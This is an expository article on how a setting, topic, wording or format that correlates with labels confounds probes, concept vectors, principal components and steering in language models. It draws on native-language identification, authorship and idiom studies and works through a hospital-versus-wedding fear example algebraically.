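# Confounding of setting or topic with labels in text datasets

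## How concepts are read from text, and how a shared setting interferes

A language model is a program that predicts text. As it processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers study these lists to learn whether a concept such as fear or deception has a stable trace in them. They usually collect labelled texts, some with the concept and some without, then run the model on both groups and look for a numerical difference. This method assumes that the groups differ in little besides the concept. Often they also differ in setting, which creates a problem statisticians call confounding. If the frightening texts take place in one sort of location and the happy ones in another, the numerical difference may come from the location rather than the emotion.

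### From a text to a vector

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the lists, with each layer recomputing every token's list based on that token and the ones before it. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama-3-8B, among other open models. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. Each list is therefore a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is why researchers speak of distances and directions.

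A story of eighty tokens has eighty activations at every layer, and anyone comparing whole stories needs one. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried the two usual solutions. One keeps only the last token's activation, since by that point the model has processed everything before it. The other averages over all T tokens:

h(text) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

The average gives every token the same weight, so in a story about a frightened patient, "corridor", "nurse" and "drip" count as much as "trembling", and there may well be more setting words than fear words. Because activations also reflect context, the one at "corridor" can carry some information about the patient's fear, and the one at "trembling" can carry some about the hospital. Using only the last token does not avoid the problem, since its activation also reflects the whole passage.

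A concept vector is a direction in activation space that researchers use to represent a concept. The simplest way to compute one is to subtract the average activation of texts without the concept from the average activation of texts with it. A new text's score is how far its activation lies along that direction.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict the label from the activation. A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum separates the labels. Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive text above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

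Principal component analysis needs no labels. The first component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. A researcher then looks at what lies at either end of a component and names it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to emotion vectors from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, and the first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. But the technique finds the largest variation of any kind, so if the texts vary more in place than in emotion, the first component may well reflect place.

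Steering uses a concept vector for writing instead of reading. While the model generates text, the researcher adds the vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Adding a good fear vector to a model's activations makes the text it writes more fearful. But this also adds any topic or style mixed into the vector, as Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*.

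### Hospitals and weddings

Suppose a researcher collects a few hundred short stories about fear and as many about joy. Most of the fear stories take place in hospitals and most of the joy stories at weddings. The researcher trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. It does so almost perfectly, and the researcher concludes that it detects fear.

A score meant to detect fear might equally detect hospitals. Both explanations predict a high score for a patient who dreads a diagnosis and a low one for a bride laughing with her sisters, and stories like these make up nearly the whole dataset. Only exceptions, such as a terrified groom or a patient who has just heard that the tumour is gone, could distinguish the two explanations, and a handful of exceptions hardly changes the overall accuracy. With no exceptions, the accuracy on these stories could not favour either explanation.

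Adding more exceptions does not fully fix this, because a score can mix the two properties. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an argument that applies directly here. Suppose a score gives a text one point for fear and half a point for a hospital. The frightened patient scores 1.5, the terrified groom 1, the relieved patient 0.5 and the bride 0. Every fear text outranks every joy text, so the AUROC is 1, the same as for a score that responds only to fear. This holds for any hospital bonus above zero and below one point. Yet moving a character into a hospital raises the score even when the character's fear stays the same.

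The general problem is that different explanations can fit the same observations equally well. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) illustrates this with a robot on a grid, where an observer sees the instructions and the start and end positions but nothing in between. One instruction is to put down a marker and the next is to turn right. The robot may do just that, or "put a marker" may make it jump to a random square and "turn right" may make it go back, put down the marker and then turn. The end position is the same either way, so the observer needs a different record to tell which explanation is right, just as the researcher needs different stories.

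The hospital setting in this example is a confound, meaning a property of the texts that correlates with the label in the dataset but is not the concept the labels are meant to mark (the target concept). Machine-learning researchers more often use the term "spurious correlations". *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes these as features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general, and adds that researchers often use the term without defining it.

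Real collections of emotional text show the same pattern as the invented example. In *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, Wegge and Klinger (2023) ran an automatic topic finder over six text collections labeled for emotions or for how people appraise events. In ISEAR, a collection of volunteers' descriptions of times they felt a given emotion, death was associated with sadness, accidents with fear, alcohol and animals with disgust, and exams with joy. Wegge and Klinger trace such patterns to the way researchers gather the texts. People who are asked for a sad memory tend to recall a momentous one, and researchers who search social media by hashtag get texts about the hashtag's subject. The associations were weaker in a later collection of event descriptions, so their strength depends on the dataset and not only on the emotions.

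Xenos and colleagues planted a confound to test how much it could damage a concept vector. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, sorted the texts into five topic groups, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single group. They then made vectors by subtracting the average over all the classes from the average for the target concept. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction was 0.849 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The steering score, which combines the strength of the concept with fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the known topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the loss. The test was small and the skew deliberate, so the results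 show what a strong confound can do but don't measure how often one occurs.

### Three ways a setting can go with a concept

The link between hospitals and fear in the example comes mostly from how the stories happened to be collected. Hospitals do hold more frightened people than most buildings, but people are also afraid in other places, such as forests and offices. Wegge and Klinger cite a starker case from research on abusive language, in which a sampling procedure made soccer appear almost exclusively in the abusive texts. This kind of link is an error for nearly any purpose, because it disappears when someone collects texts differently.

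A death causes both a funeral and grief, so the two go together in the world, and a careful, representative sample of texts would also show the link. But each can appear without the other. People grieve in supermarkets, for example, and Wegge and Klinger think pride is a better label than sadness for the sentence "I organized the service for my aunt's funeral".

A dataset can show how often funerals and grief occur together, and a better sample can show whether the link is stable, but neither fact determines whether a user should want a grief vector to use that link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this with the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Moonlight does not move the sea, but someone could predict the tide fairly well by measuring moonlight. In a survey of machine-learning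 papers, they found that researchers rarely call a correlation spurious on causal grounds. Researchers instead ask whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it does harm.

Whether a grief vector should also respond to funerals depends on what the vector is for. If someone is sorting a newspaper archive for articles likely to concern grief, funerals can count, because they improve the guess. If someone steers a model towards grief and gets coffins and hymns in a story about a divorce, the vector is defective. A scientist who claims to have found the model's representation of grief has a similar problem with such a vector, because the claim covers grief in a supermarket as well as at a graveside. Most work on concept vectors makes claims or interventions of this stricter kind, and for those a real-world link can mislead as badly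 as an accidental one.

Danger is more closely tied to fear than funerals are to grief. Philosophers distinguish the thing a person fears, such as a bear on the path, from the property the person ascribes to it by fearing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emotion* (2018) calls this property the emotion's formal object, which for fear is danger. On this view, a person cannot intelligibly fear something without evaluating it as dangerous, so a fear vector with no trace of danger would be missing part of the concept. Philosophers disagree about which formal object belongs to which emotion, and the view concerns danger as the frightened person sees it. A person can fear a harmless spider, and a climber on a cliff can be in danger without feeling fear. If all the fear stories in a dataset take place on cliffs, the cliffs are therefore still a confound, even though the danger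 they bring is part of what the label means.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a test that helps to separate such cases. A feature's probability of necessity is how likely the label is to change when the feature is changed, and its probability of sufficiency is how likely the label is to appear when the feature is added to a text that lacks it. A director's name in a film review is low on both, since replacing Spielberg with someone else leaves the review just as favourable. The word "not" is often necessary and seldom sufficient. By this test, hospitals are like the director's name, because a frightened patient can be rewritten as a frightened passenger. Perceived danger is more like "not". Funerals are also mostly like the director's name, because grief can remain when the setting changes. They differ from hospitals only in that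 their link to the label also holds outside the dataset. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's representations significantly hurt its performance, so the distinction matters in practice.

Training a probe does not separate properties that naturally go with a label from those that match it only because of how the data were sampled. Klein compared two properties of product reviews. Negation words are naturally more common in negative reviews (64%, against 30% of positive ones), while first-person wording is about equally common in both. Klein then resampled the training data so that each property in turn matched the label nine times out of ten. Adding or removing first-person wording shifted the typical probe's score by 12 to 17% of the gap between negative and positive reviews, compared with 5 to 6% for negation. The property with no natural tie to sentiment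 therefore had the larger effect. The probes relied on the correlation in the training set, and a researcher has to judge whether that correlation belongs there.

### Wording, length and format

Klein's two properties concern wording rather than setting, and much of the evidence on confounds also covers features other than setting. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists ways that two sets of prompts often differ besides the target concept: length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. These differences can distort a vector in the same way a setting does, but they need different repairs.

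Wording is the hardest feature to separate from setting, since text conveys a setting only through words. In a frightening story set in a hospital, "nurse" and "ward" come from the setting, while "froze" and "trembled" come from the fear and would also appear in a story about a frightening wedding. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much can be learned from vocabulary alone, using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Averaging these lists over a story discards word order and context. The averages still identified twelve emotions with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, in stories written to avoid naming the emotion and on topics absent from training. Every emotion had the same list of topics, so subject matter is unlikely to explain most of this result; stories about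 grief share words associated with grief. Some of the shared words may still describe scenes, because the instructions suggested that the writing model convey the emotion through the situation, among other means.

Format is easier to isolate than setting. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions that are supposed to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and wrapped all 36 combinations around identical task text. Two directions from the same pair of framings, built on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Between different pairs of framings, the similarity dropped to 0.37. Setting cannot explain the drop, because the tasks were the same for every pair. The standard set of texts for scoring these directions also has a format problem. Its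 "testing" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its "deployment" examples are real users' requests, so surface form alone largely separates them. Spreading both labels evenly over hospitals and weddings would not remove a format difference like this, and trimming every story to a hundred words would not change which settings the frightened characters appear in.

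## Early evidence from identifying writers and idioms

Researchers met this problem in text classification well before they began looking for concepts inside language models. Some of the clearest evidence comes from native language identification, which means guessing a writer's first language from text they wrote in a second one, usually English. An Italian speaker may write "sensible" for "sensitive" because Italian has *sensibile*, and a Japanese speaker may leave out articles. A program that detects these habits is picking up effects of the first language. But people also write about where they live, so a program can often guess the language from the topic instead, much as a score meant to measure fear can respond to hospitals.

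### Essay questions that differed between languages

Brooke and Hirst (2012) trace the task to Koppel and colleagues, who in 2005 sorted English essays by the writer's first language, which was one of five European languages. The essays came from the International Corpus of Learner English (ICLE), which most later researchers also used. Its second version holds 6,085 essays by university students from 16 first-language backgrounds. A central team drew up a list of essay topics, but organisers in each country had some freedom in using it. In *Native language detection with ‘cheap’ learner corpora*, Brooke and Hirst (2013) report that many of the French students' essays were about literature, religion or politics, while Japanese students often wrote about learning English or their favourite places to travel.

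To measure the effect, Brooke and Hirst took 200 essays each by French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese speakers and split them in half, once at random and once so that all of a language group's essays on the same topic were in the same half. They trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. Accuracy was 96.5% with the random split and 86.1% with the split by topic, where guessing gives 25%. The accuracy of a classifier that used only single letters and pairs of letters fell from 82.9% to 50.2%.

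A classifier based on function words also lost accuracy, from 85.2% to 77.1%. Many researchers had assumed that these words were safe features that reflected only style, because words such as "the", "of" and "but" appear in texts on any subject. Brooke and Hirst suggest that register varies with topic, so a formal essay on religion and a personal story about a holiday differ in their grammar as well as their nouns. The full effect may be larger, because two topics in different halves could still share a broader subject such as politics, which is a form of topic leakage between training and test texts.

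Brooke and Hirst tested classifiers that identified which of seven native languages a writer spoke. Accuracy was 93.8% when they trained and tested on ICLE, but 26.7% when they trained on ICLE and tested on journal entries from Lang-8, a website where learners practise writing. Guessing gives about 14%. The classifier trained on ICLE labelled most of the journal entries Japanese, apparently because the Japanese essays in ICLE contained the most personal stories. The journal writers also seemed less proficient than the ICLE students, so topic and genre may not explain the whole drop. Another classifier, based on recurring word sequences, kept a high accuracy when trained on ICLE and tested on three other collections with different topics.

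Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues (2013) built a new collection, *TOEFL11*, to avoid the problem. It contains 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, with 1,100 essays for each of eleven first languages, spread as evenly as possible over eight essay questions. All the essays came through the same computer system, which removed another confound found in ICLE, where character encodings and annotations differed between languages. Malmasi and Dras (2017), in *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization*, report that one system reached 90.1% accuracy within ICLE, but only 26.6% when its developers trained it on ICLE and tested it on TOEFL11, using the seven languages the two collections share.

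The prompts in TOEFL11 are not perfectly balanced across native languages. Prompt 6 has 12 essays by Italian speakers and 28 by German speakers, against 142 by Japanese and 157 by Spanish speakers. Still, knowing only the prompt helps very little in guessing a writer's native language. Always guessing the most common language for an essay's prompt would be right 11.4% of the time, compared with 9.1% for blind guessing.

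Blanchard and colleagues deliberately left one imbalance in place, in the essay scores. German speakers wrote 15 low-scoring essays and 673 high-scoring ones, while Japanese speakers wrote 233 and 188. Balancing the scores would have stopped a classifier from using the quality of the English as a clue. They decided against it because they regarded proficiency as a genuine difference between the groups, a judgment that, as with funerals and grief, could not be made from the data alone.

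### Training a network to ignore the topic

Balancing the prompts controls the question, but writers can still mention their home country in the answer. Posts on Reddit, a discussion site, have no prompts to balance. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) collected English Reddit posts by native speakers of ten languages and trained a neural network to identify the writer's first language, using about 260,000 posts from forums about Europe. Its accuracy was 52.5% on new posts from the same forums and 25.7% on posts from unrelated forums, compared with 10% for guessing.

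Kumar and colleagues then listed the words most overrepresented in each group's posts. The Greek speakers' list began with "greek", "greece", "greeks", "syriza" and "macedonia", and the French speakers' list included Sarkozy, Macron and Fillon. Almost all the top words named places, nationalities or politicians. When they masked the top 20 words in the test posts, accuracy in the Europe-related forums fell from 52.5% to 32.8%. In the other forums, where these words were rarer, it fell only to 21.0%. One Swedish speaker had mentioned Poland, and the network labelled the writer Polish.

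Masking is a crude remedy, however. Brooke and Hirst describe an earlier attempt to filter topic words out of ICLE. The filter removed "society" and "prison" from an essay but left "punish", "criminal" and "rehabilitate". Brooke and Hirst expected that removing more words would soon destroy real evidence of a writer's first language, such as a preference for English words that resemble words in that language.

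Kumar and colleagues instead tried to train a network whose internal representation carried no information about the topic. An encoder h turns a text x into a list of numbers, h(x), and a classifier c predicts the language y from that list. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the topic from the same list. The encoder is trained to make the classifier accurate and the adversary inaccurate.

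The adversary needs a topic to predict, and the posts had no topic labels. Kumar and colleagues therefore computed one from the overrepresented words. For each language, they gave every word w a probability that rises with its overrepresentation in that group's posts, and multiplied the probabilities over all n words of a text:

p(y | x) ∝ p(w₁ | y) × p(w₂ | y) × … × p(wₙ | y)

This gives each Reddit post ten proportions that add up to 1. A post full of "Athens" and "Syriza" gets a high Greek proportion whoever wrote it. These proportions, t, served as the post's topic. Training then went as follows:

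1. Train the encoder and classifier to predict the language, without an adversary, until they stop improving. At this stage h(x) contains plenty of topic information.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and train the adversary to predict the topic, by minimising CE(adv(h(x)), t). CE, the cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and train the encoder and classifier to minimise CE(c(h(x)), y) + CE(adv(h(x)), U), where U gives every topic the same proportion. The first term is small when the language is right, and the second when the adversary's output is uniform.
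4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

This did not work with a single adversary. After each round of step 3, the adversary's output was uniform, as intended, but in the next round of step 2 it learned to predict the topics accurately again. The encoder had only re-encoded the topic information in a form that the previous adversary could not use. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a new adversary in every round and kept the old ones. For each update in step 3, they picked one adversary at random from this pool, so the encoder had to prevent all of them from predicting the topic. Similarly, one classifier's failure to detect a setting does not prove that the setting has been removed from a finished concept vector.

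Besides the Reddit posts, they used TOEFL essays by speakers of eleven languages. They trained on essays from seven of the eight prompts, tested on the eighth, and averaged the accuracy after repeating this for every prompt. The style-only baseline was a simple classifier that used function words, sequences of parts of speech and sentence length. Gradient reversal is an older adversarial method that trains all parts of the model at once and flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it to the encoder.

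| Accuracy (%) | Reddit, Europe-related forums | Reddit, other forums | Essays, prompts seen in training | Essays, prompt left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 52.5 | 25.7 | 62.0 | 58.3 |
| Style-only baseline | 21.2 | 18.5 | 55.3 | 50.9 |
| Gradient reversal | 22.5 | 15.7 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| Several adversaries, topics from an automatic topic finder | 46.2 | 21.9 | 59.1 | 50.1 |
| Several adversaries, topics from overrepresented words | 48.8 | 22.9 | 61.9 | 60.4 |

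On a left-out prompt, the full method reached 60.4%, compared with 50.9% for the style-only baseline and 58.3% for the plain network, so the adversaries added only about two points. On Reddit, where the confound was much stronger, the adversarial network did worse than the plain one, even in the unrelated forums.

That last result does not quite mean that the method failed, because people mention their countries in unrelated forums too, so place names remain a useful clue there. With the top 20 words masked, the two networks scored almost the same in those forums, at 21.6% for the adversarial one and 21.0% for the plain one, which suggests that the plain network's lead came from the masked words. In the Europe-related forums, masking lowered the adversarial network's score by 10 points and the plain network's by nearly 20. The adversarial network therefore depended less on topic, but there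 is little sign that it recognised first languages any better.

The adversarial network's predictions also still depended partly on topic. Kumar and colleagues found that the words given most attention by the plain network were all geographical, while those given most attention by the adversarial network were words like "the", "in", "to" and "of", which learners of English often find hard to use. But a second technique, which measures how strongly each word affects the prediction, still placed Greece, Romania, France and Finland among the adversarial network's top words.

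### Separating authors from their topics

Individual writers also return to the same subjects, so a program that seems to recognise someone's style may be recognising a favourite topic. In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) devised a test in which relying on topic produces a recognisable kind of error. They used 508 *Guardian* articles by 13 writers on four topics. In each run, they split twelve of the writers into two groups of six. The training articles might all be about politics for the first group and society for the second, with the topics swapped in the test articles.

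A model that relies on topic will tend to attribute a first-group author's article on society to someone in the second group, whereas a model that cannot tell similar styles apart will often pick the wrong person within the right group. If errors were random, about 55% would fall in the other group, since six of the eleven wrong authors are there. A classifier based on sequences of parts of speech made 59% of its errors in the other group, compared with 83% for a method that trained a separate language model for each author, starting from BERT, a widely used model from 2018. This difference did not show up in ordinary accuracy on new topics, which Altakrori and colleagues measured at 71.0% for the first method and 71.1% for the second.

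Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, changed the training data instead. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on sets of three Reddit posts: one post, another by the same author, and a third by someone else. The model had to learn to place the two posts by the same author closer together. They drew the third post either at random, from the same forum as the first, or from the same conversation. Posts in the same conversation are about roughly the same thing, so topic is of little help in ruling out the wrong author.

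The model trained with random third posts had the highest score, 77%, on tests built the same way, but its accuracy fell to 59% when the third post came from the same conversation. The model trained on conversations scored 70% and 68% on the same two tests. Choosing a model by its highest score alone would have favored the one that relied most on topic.

Wegmann and colleagues also tested whether models match sentences by style or by content. Given an informal sentence, for example, a model had to choose between an informal sentence about something else, which was the correct answer, and a formal paraphrase of the original. RoBERTa chose correctly 5% of the time before this training, 24% after training with random posts, 32% with posts from the same forum and 42% with posts from the same conversation. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best model matched by content more often than by style.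 The test is hard because a paraphrase shares many words with the original. But some topic information also remains within a conversation. If one person writes "my husband" and another "my wife", the content alone suggests that they are different people.

### Idioms and topic-aware probing

Topic-aware probing applies a similar test to a language model's activations, which brings it closer to the work on concept vectors. Its main test case was idioms. The phrase "makes a face" is idiomatic when someone makes a face at a teacher and literal when someone makes a face on a snowman with a carrot. A probe has to identify the sense from the sentence's average activation.

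The procedure first sorts the labelled sentences into groups with an automatic topic finder. A probe trains on four fifths of the sentences in one group. Its AUROC on the remaining fifth is the score for a seen topic, and its AUROC on sentences from the other groups is the score for unseen topics. The researchers repeated this for every group in ten groupings, each with between 5 and 50 topics. If the probe does much better on the seen topic than on unseen ones, it has probably relied on topic.

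For idioms, tested on 2,566 sentences containing 53 expressions, the average gap between scores on seen and unseen topics was 0.09 to 0.13 at every layer of BERT and RoBERTa. As a control, the researchers trained probes to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, which doesn't change the topic. The gap in the control never exceeded 0.026 and was usually below 0.01, so the procedure does not create large gaps by itself. For idioms, scores on both seen and unseen topics rose in the later layers, while the gap stayed about the same. Those layers evidently held more useful information beyond topic, which helped the probes but did not make them less dependent on topic.

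Part of the gap may instead come from unfamiliar expressions. Sentences with the same expression, especially in its literal sense, tended to fall into the same topic group, so a probe tested on a new topic was often tested on new expressions too. The researchers also compared ten tasks and found that BERT and RoBERTa tended to do better on those where topic mattered more. The correlations were only 0.28 and 0.33, which is weak support for the broader claim that such models rely mainly on topic.

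### Misleading clues and newer language models

Large language models can now identify a writer's first language without training on the task, but misleading clues can still sway them. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) gave three open models 440 TOEFL11 essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers and told them to judge only the language, ignoring clues such as names and cultural references. Llama-3.3-70B scored 96.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and false identifications.

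Uluslu and colleagues then added a signature to the end of the otherwise unchanged essays, with a name and address from the wrong country. The score dropped to 24.6, about the level of guessing. When they instead added a stereotyped remark, such as one about drinking espresso standing at the bar, the score was 31.0. The balanced prompts of TOEFL11 did not prevent this, because the added clues were unrelated to the essay question. The models' explanations did not mention the signatures and often cited grammatical rules that do not exist.

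Blanking out names and places brought the score with misleading signatures back to 95.6. With the stereotypes, the score was 28.3, because a remark about espresso contains no name to remove. Uluslu and colleagues had more success dividing the work among four instances of the model. Three examined grammar, vocabulary and idioms separately, and the fourth chose the language from their reports without seeing the essay. This method scored between 73.1 and 74.6 with and without added clues, about 23 points below the direct method on unaltered essays. Some of the difference may come from the direct method's use of names and cultural references already in the essays. But the reports also give the fourth instance little to work with when an essay has few errors, so the difference does not measure how much such references contributed. The added clues were blunt, and newer models may follow the instruction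 better than the ones tested, which date from 2024 and 2025.

Topic can also distort comparisons over time. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained language models to identify authors' first languages from research abstracts, with American and British English as two of the eight groups. Their version of Qwen3-14B was 72.8% accurate on computational linguistics abstracts from 2015 or earlier, 65.0% on those from 2016 to 2022, and 63.3% on those from 2023 to 2025. They attribute the decline to translation and writing tools that make everyone's English more alike, but acknowledge that the field's topics changed over the same years and that they did not control for this.

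In their second experiment, they kept the topics fixed by having other language models rewrite the same abstracts, then tested the classifier again. On the oldest abstracts, GPT-4o's rewrites lowered its F1 from 0.726 to 0.462. A classifier that used only topic should have kept most of its score, so much of the signal probably came from wording. The remaining score is far above the one in eight that guessing would give, and could come from topic or from phrasing habits that survived the rewriting.

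## How a setting enters averages, classifiers and principal components

The studies of writers and idioms measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when the topic changes. But someone building a concept vector needs to know which direction a method returns when a setting correlates with the label, and how far that direction is from the concept's. We can work out both with a little algebra, and the results differ for averages, classifiers and principal components.

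### Splitting an activation into parts

Take a text with label y, which is 1 for fear and 0 for joy, that takes place in setting k. Its activation is a sum of five parts:

h = b + y·c + sₖ + y·iₖ + ε

The baseline b is common to all the texts. The concept effect c is what fear adds, averaged over the settings, and the setting effect sₖ is what setting k, such as a hospital or a wedding, adds whether or not anyone is afraid. The interaction iₖ is the extra change when fear occurs in setting k, since a patient's dread of a diagnosis may not have the same effect as a groom's dread of giving a speech. The interactions average to zero across the settings. The noise ε is everything else specific to the individual text, and it averages to zero within each combination of label and setting.

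Two labels and K settings give 2K group averages. With the interaction included, the formula has 2K free terms, so it can match every average exactly. Only leaving out the interaction requires a strong assumption.

### Averages

Let pₖ be the share of fear texts that take place in setting k, and qₖ the share of joy texts that do. Averaging the formula over each label and subtracting gives the concept vector:

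v = c + Σ (pₖ − qₖ) sₖ + Σ pₖ iₖ

The baseline cancels, but each setting effect remains, multiplied by the difference between that setting's frequency in fear stories and in joy stories. The noise also remains, though it shrinks as the collection grows. The setting terms do not shrink, so ten thousand stories with the same imbalance give a vector with less noise than five hundred but the same error from setting.

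If every setting is equally common under both labels, the second term is zero, but the third may not be. For example, if 80% of the fear texts and 80% of the joy texts are set in hospitals, the settings are balanced between labels, but the fear vector mostly reflects patients' fear. If the settings are also equally common within each label, the interactions cancel and v equals c. With only a few settings, though, c depends on which ones the researcher chose.

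Two dimensions are enough for an example. Suppose fear adds (1, 0) and a hospital adds (0, 3), while joy and weddings add nothing and there is no interaction. The hospital's effect is larger because a setting can colour most of the words in a story. If 90% of the fear texts but only 10% of the joy texts take place in hospitals, then:

- average of the fear texts = (1, 0.9 × 3) = (1, 2.7)
- average of the joy texts = (0, 0.1 × 3) = (0, 0.3)
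- difference = (1, 2.4)

The difference has length 2.6, so its cosine with the fear axis is 1 / 2.6 = 0.38. Its cosine with the hospital axis is 0.92, not far above what Xenos and colleagues measured with their planted topic. Along this vector, a frightened patient at (1, 3) scores 3.15, and a happy bride at (0, 0) scores 0. The exceptions are ranked in the wrong order, with a joyful hospital text scoring 2.77 and a fearful wedding text scoring 0.38.

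AUROC, the usual measure of quality, does not show this. With random noise of variance 0.25 on each axis, the vector (1, 2.4) has an AUROC of 0.94 on the skewed collection, and the correct vector, (1, 0), has 0.92. A researcher who chose between them by AUROC would pick the one that mostly detects hospitals. Within only hospitals or only weddings, the AUROC of (1, 2.4) drops to 0.71, while that of the correct vector stays at 0.92.

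With equal shares of hospital texts, the two averages are (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), and their difference is (1, 0). Because the hospital's effect is three times the size of fear's, the share of hospital texts can differ between the labels by no more than about 11 percentage points if the cosine is to stay above 0.95.

Combining two collections whose imbalances run in opposite directions can also cancel the imbalances. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. In statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model assigns to the text. In the negated statements, with "is not in", the correlation is −0.63. Marks and Tegmark computed one difference of averages from the plain statements and another from both kinds together,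 then added each to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a model that labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.77 with the plain statements and 0.85 with both kinds. But the same remedy failed for comparisons of numbers, where adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.26, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

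A theorem supports using averages, but confounding limits what it means. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) consider pairs of texts, one with the target behaviour (h₊) and one without it (h₋), and ask which single vector v best turns the second kind into the first. They measure the error by the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², which is smallest when v is the average of the differences, for the same reason that the mean of a list of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to them. This v is the best shift from one group of texts to the other, whatever separates them. If the frightened stories are set in hospitals and the happy ones at weddings, v also includes the change of setting from wedding to hospital.

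### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier uses the difference of averages too, but it also takes account of how much the activations vary within each label. The oldest version, Fisher's linear discriminant, has a formula:

w = Σ⁻¹ v

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a label. When the axes vary independently, the formula divides the difference on each axis by the variance on that axis. Most researchers instead train probes by logistic regression, which has no such formula. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two methods give the same direction if each label's activations are normally distributed, Σ is the same for every label, and the data are unlimited.

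In the example, the variance on the fear axis within a label is just the noise, 0.25. On the hospital axis, the exceptions add to it. Nine tenths of the frightened characters are in hospitals and one tenth are not, which contributes 3² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81, for a total of 1.06. The Fisher direction is therefore

w = (1 / 0.25, 2.4 / 1.06) = (4, 2.26)

Its cosine with the fear axis is 0.87, compared with 0.38 for the difference of averages. It improves because the texts about terrified grooms and relieved patients spread each label out along the hospital axis, and the formula gives less weight to an axis with a lot of spread within labels.

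A cosine of 0.87 is too low here to rank the texts correctly. A hospital raises the score by 3 × 2.26 = 6.8 and fear raises it by 4, so the joyful hospital text still outranks the fearful wedding text. The small angle matters because the setting's effect is so large.

A better classifier would not solve the problem either, because using the setting improves accuracy on this collection. Hospitals are nine times as common among the fear texts as among the joy texts, so finding a hospital multiplies the odds of fear by 9. A score of 0 on the fear axis, where joyful texts centre, divides the odds by e², or about 7.4, which leaves odds of 1.2 to 1 in favour of fear. The most accurate classifier possible, given these data, would therefore label a typical text about a relieved patient as fear.

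A classifier relies more on the setting when the concept shows less clearly. If the noise variance on the fear axis rises from 0.25 to 1, the Fisher direction becomes (1, 2.26) and its cosine with the fear axis drops to 0.40, almost as low as for the averages. Probes for subtle or indirectly expressed concepts therefore probably rely on settings more than probes for obvious ones, even when the texts are equally skewed.

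A very clear concept does not guarantee a clean probe either. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study the most favourable case, in which the concept's own features separate the labels perfectly and occupy their own dimensions. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the gap between the dividing line and the texts nearest to it. It goes roughly as follows:

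1. Start with the ideal classifier, which uses only the concept, and find the texts nearest to its dividing line.
2. Suppose that among these few texts, another property lines up with the label.
3. Give that property a small weight. The nearest texts all move away from the line.
4. The other texts had room to spare, so for a small enough weight none of them becomes the new nearest text at the old distance.
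5. The margin is now wider, so the ideal classifier was not the one that training would choose.

The classifier was already perfect, so the extra property does not improve its accuracy. This case can arise in practice because a few hundred texts in a space of 4,096 dimensions can nearly always be separated perfectly, and on separable data logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution if training continues long enough. The condition in step 2 concerns only the texts nearest the line, so a setting that is balanced over the whole collection could still have an effect if it is unbalanced among those texts.

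If all the fear texts are set in hospitals and all the joy texts at weddings, every method fails in the same way. The difference of averages is (1, 3). The setting no longer varies within a label, so both variances are 0.25 and the Fisher direction is (4, 12), which points the same way as the difference of averages. The data would look identical if fear added (1, 3) and hospitals added nothing, so no calculation on these activations can distinguish the two cases.

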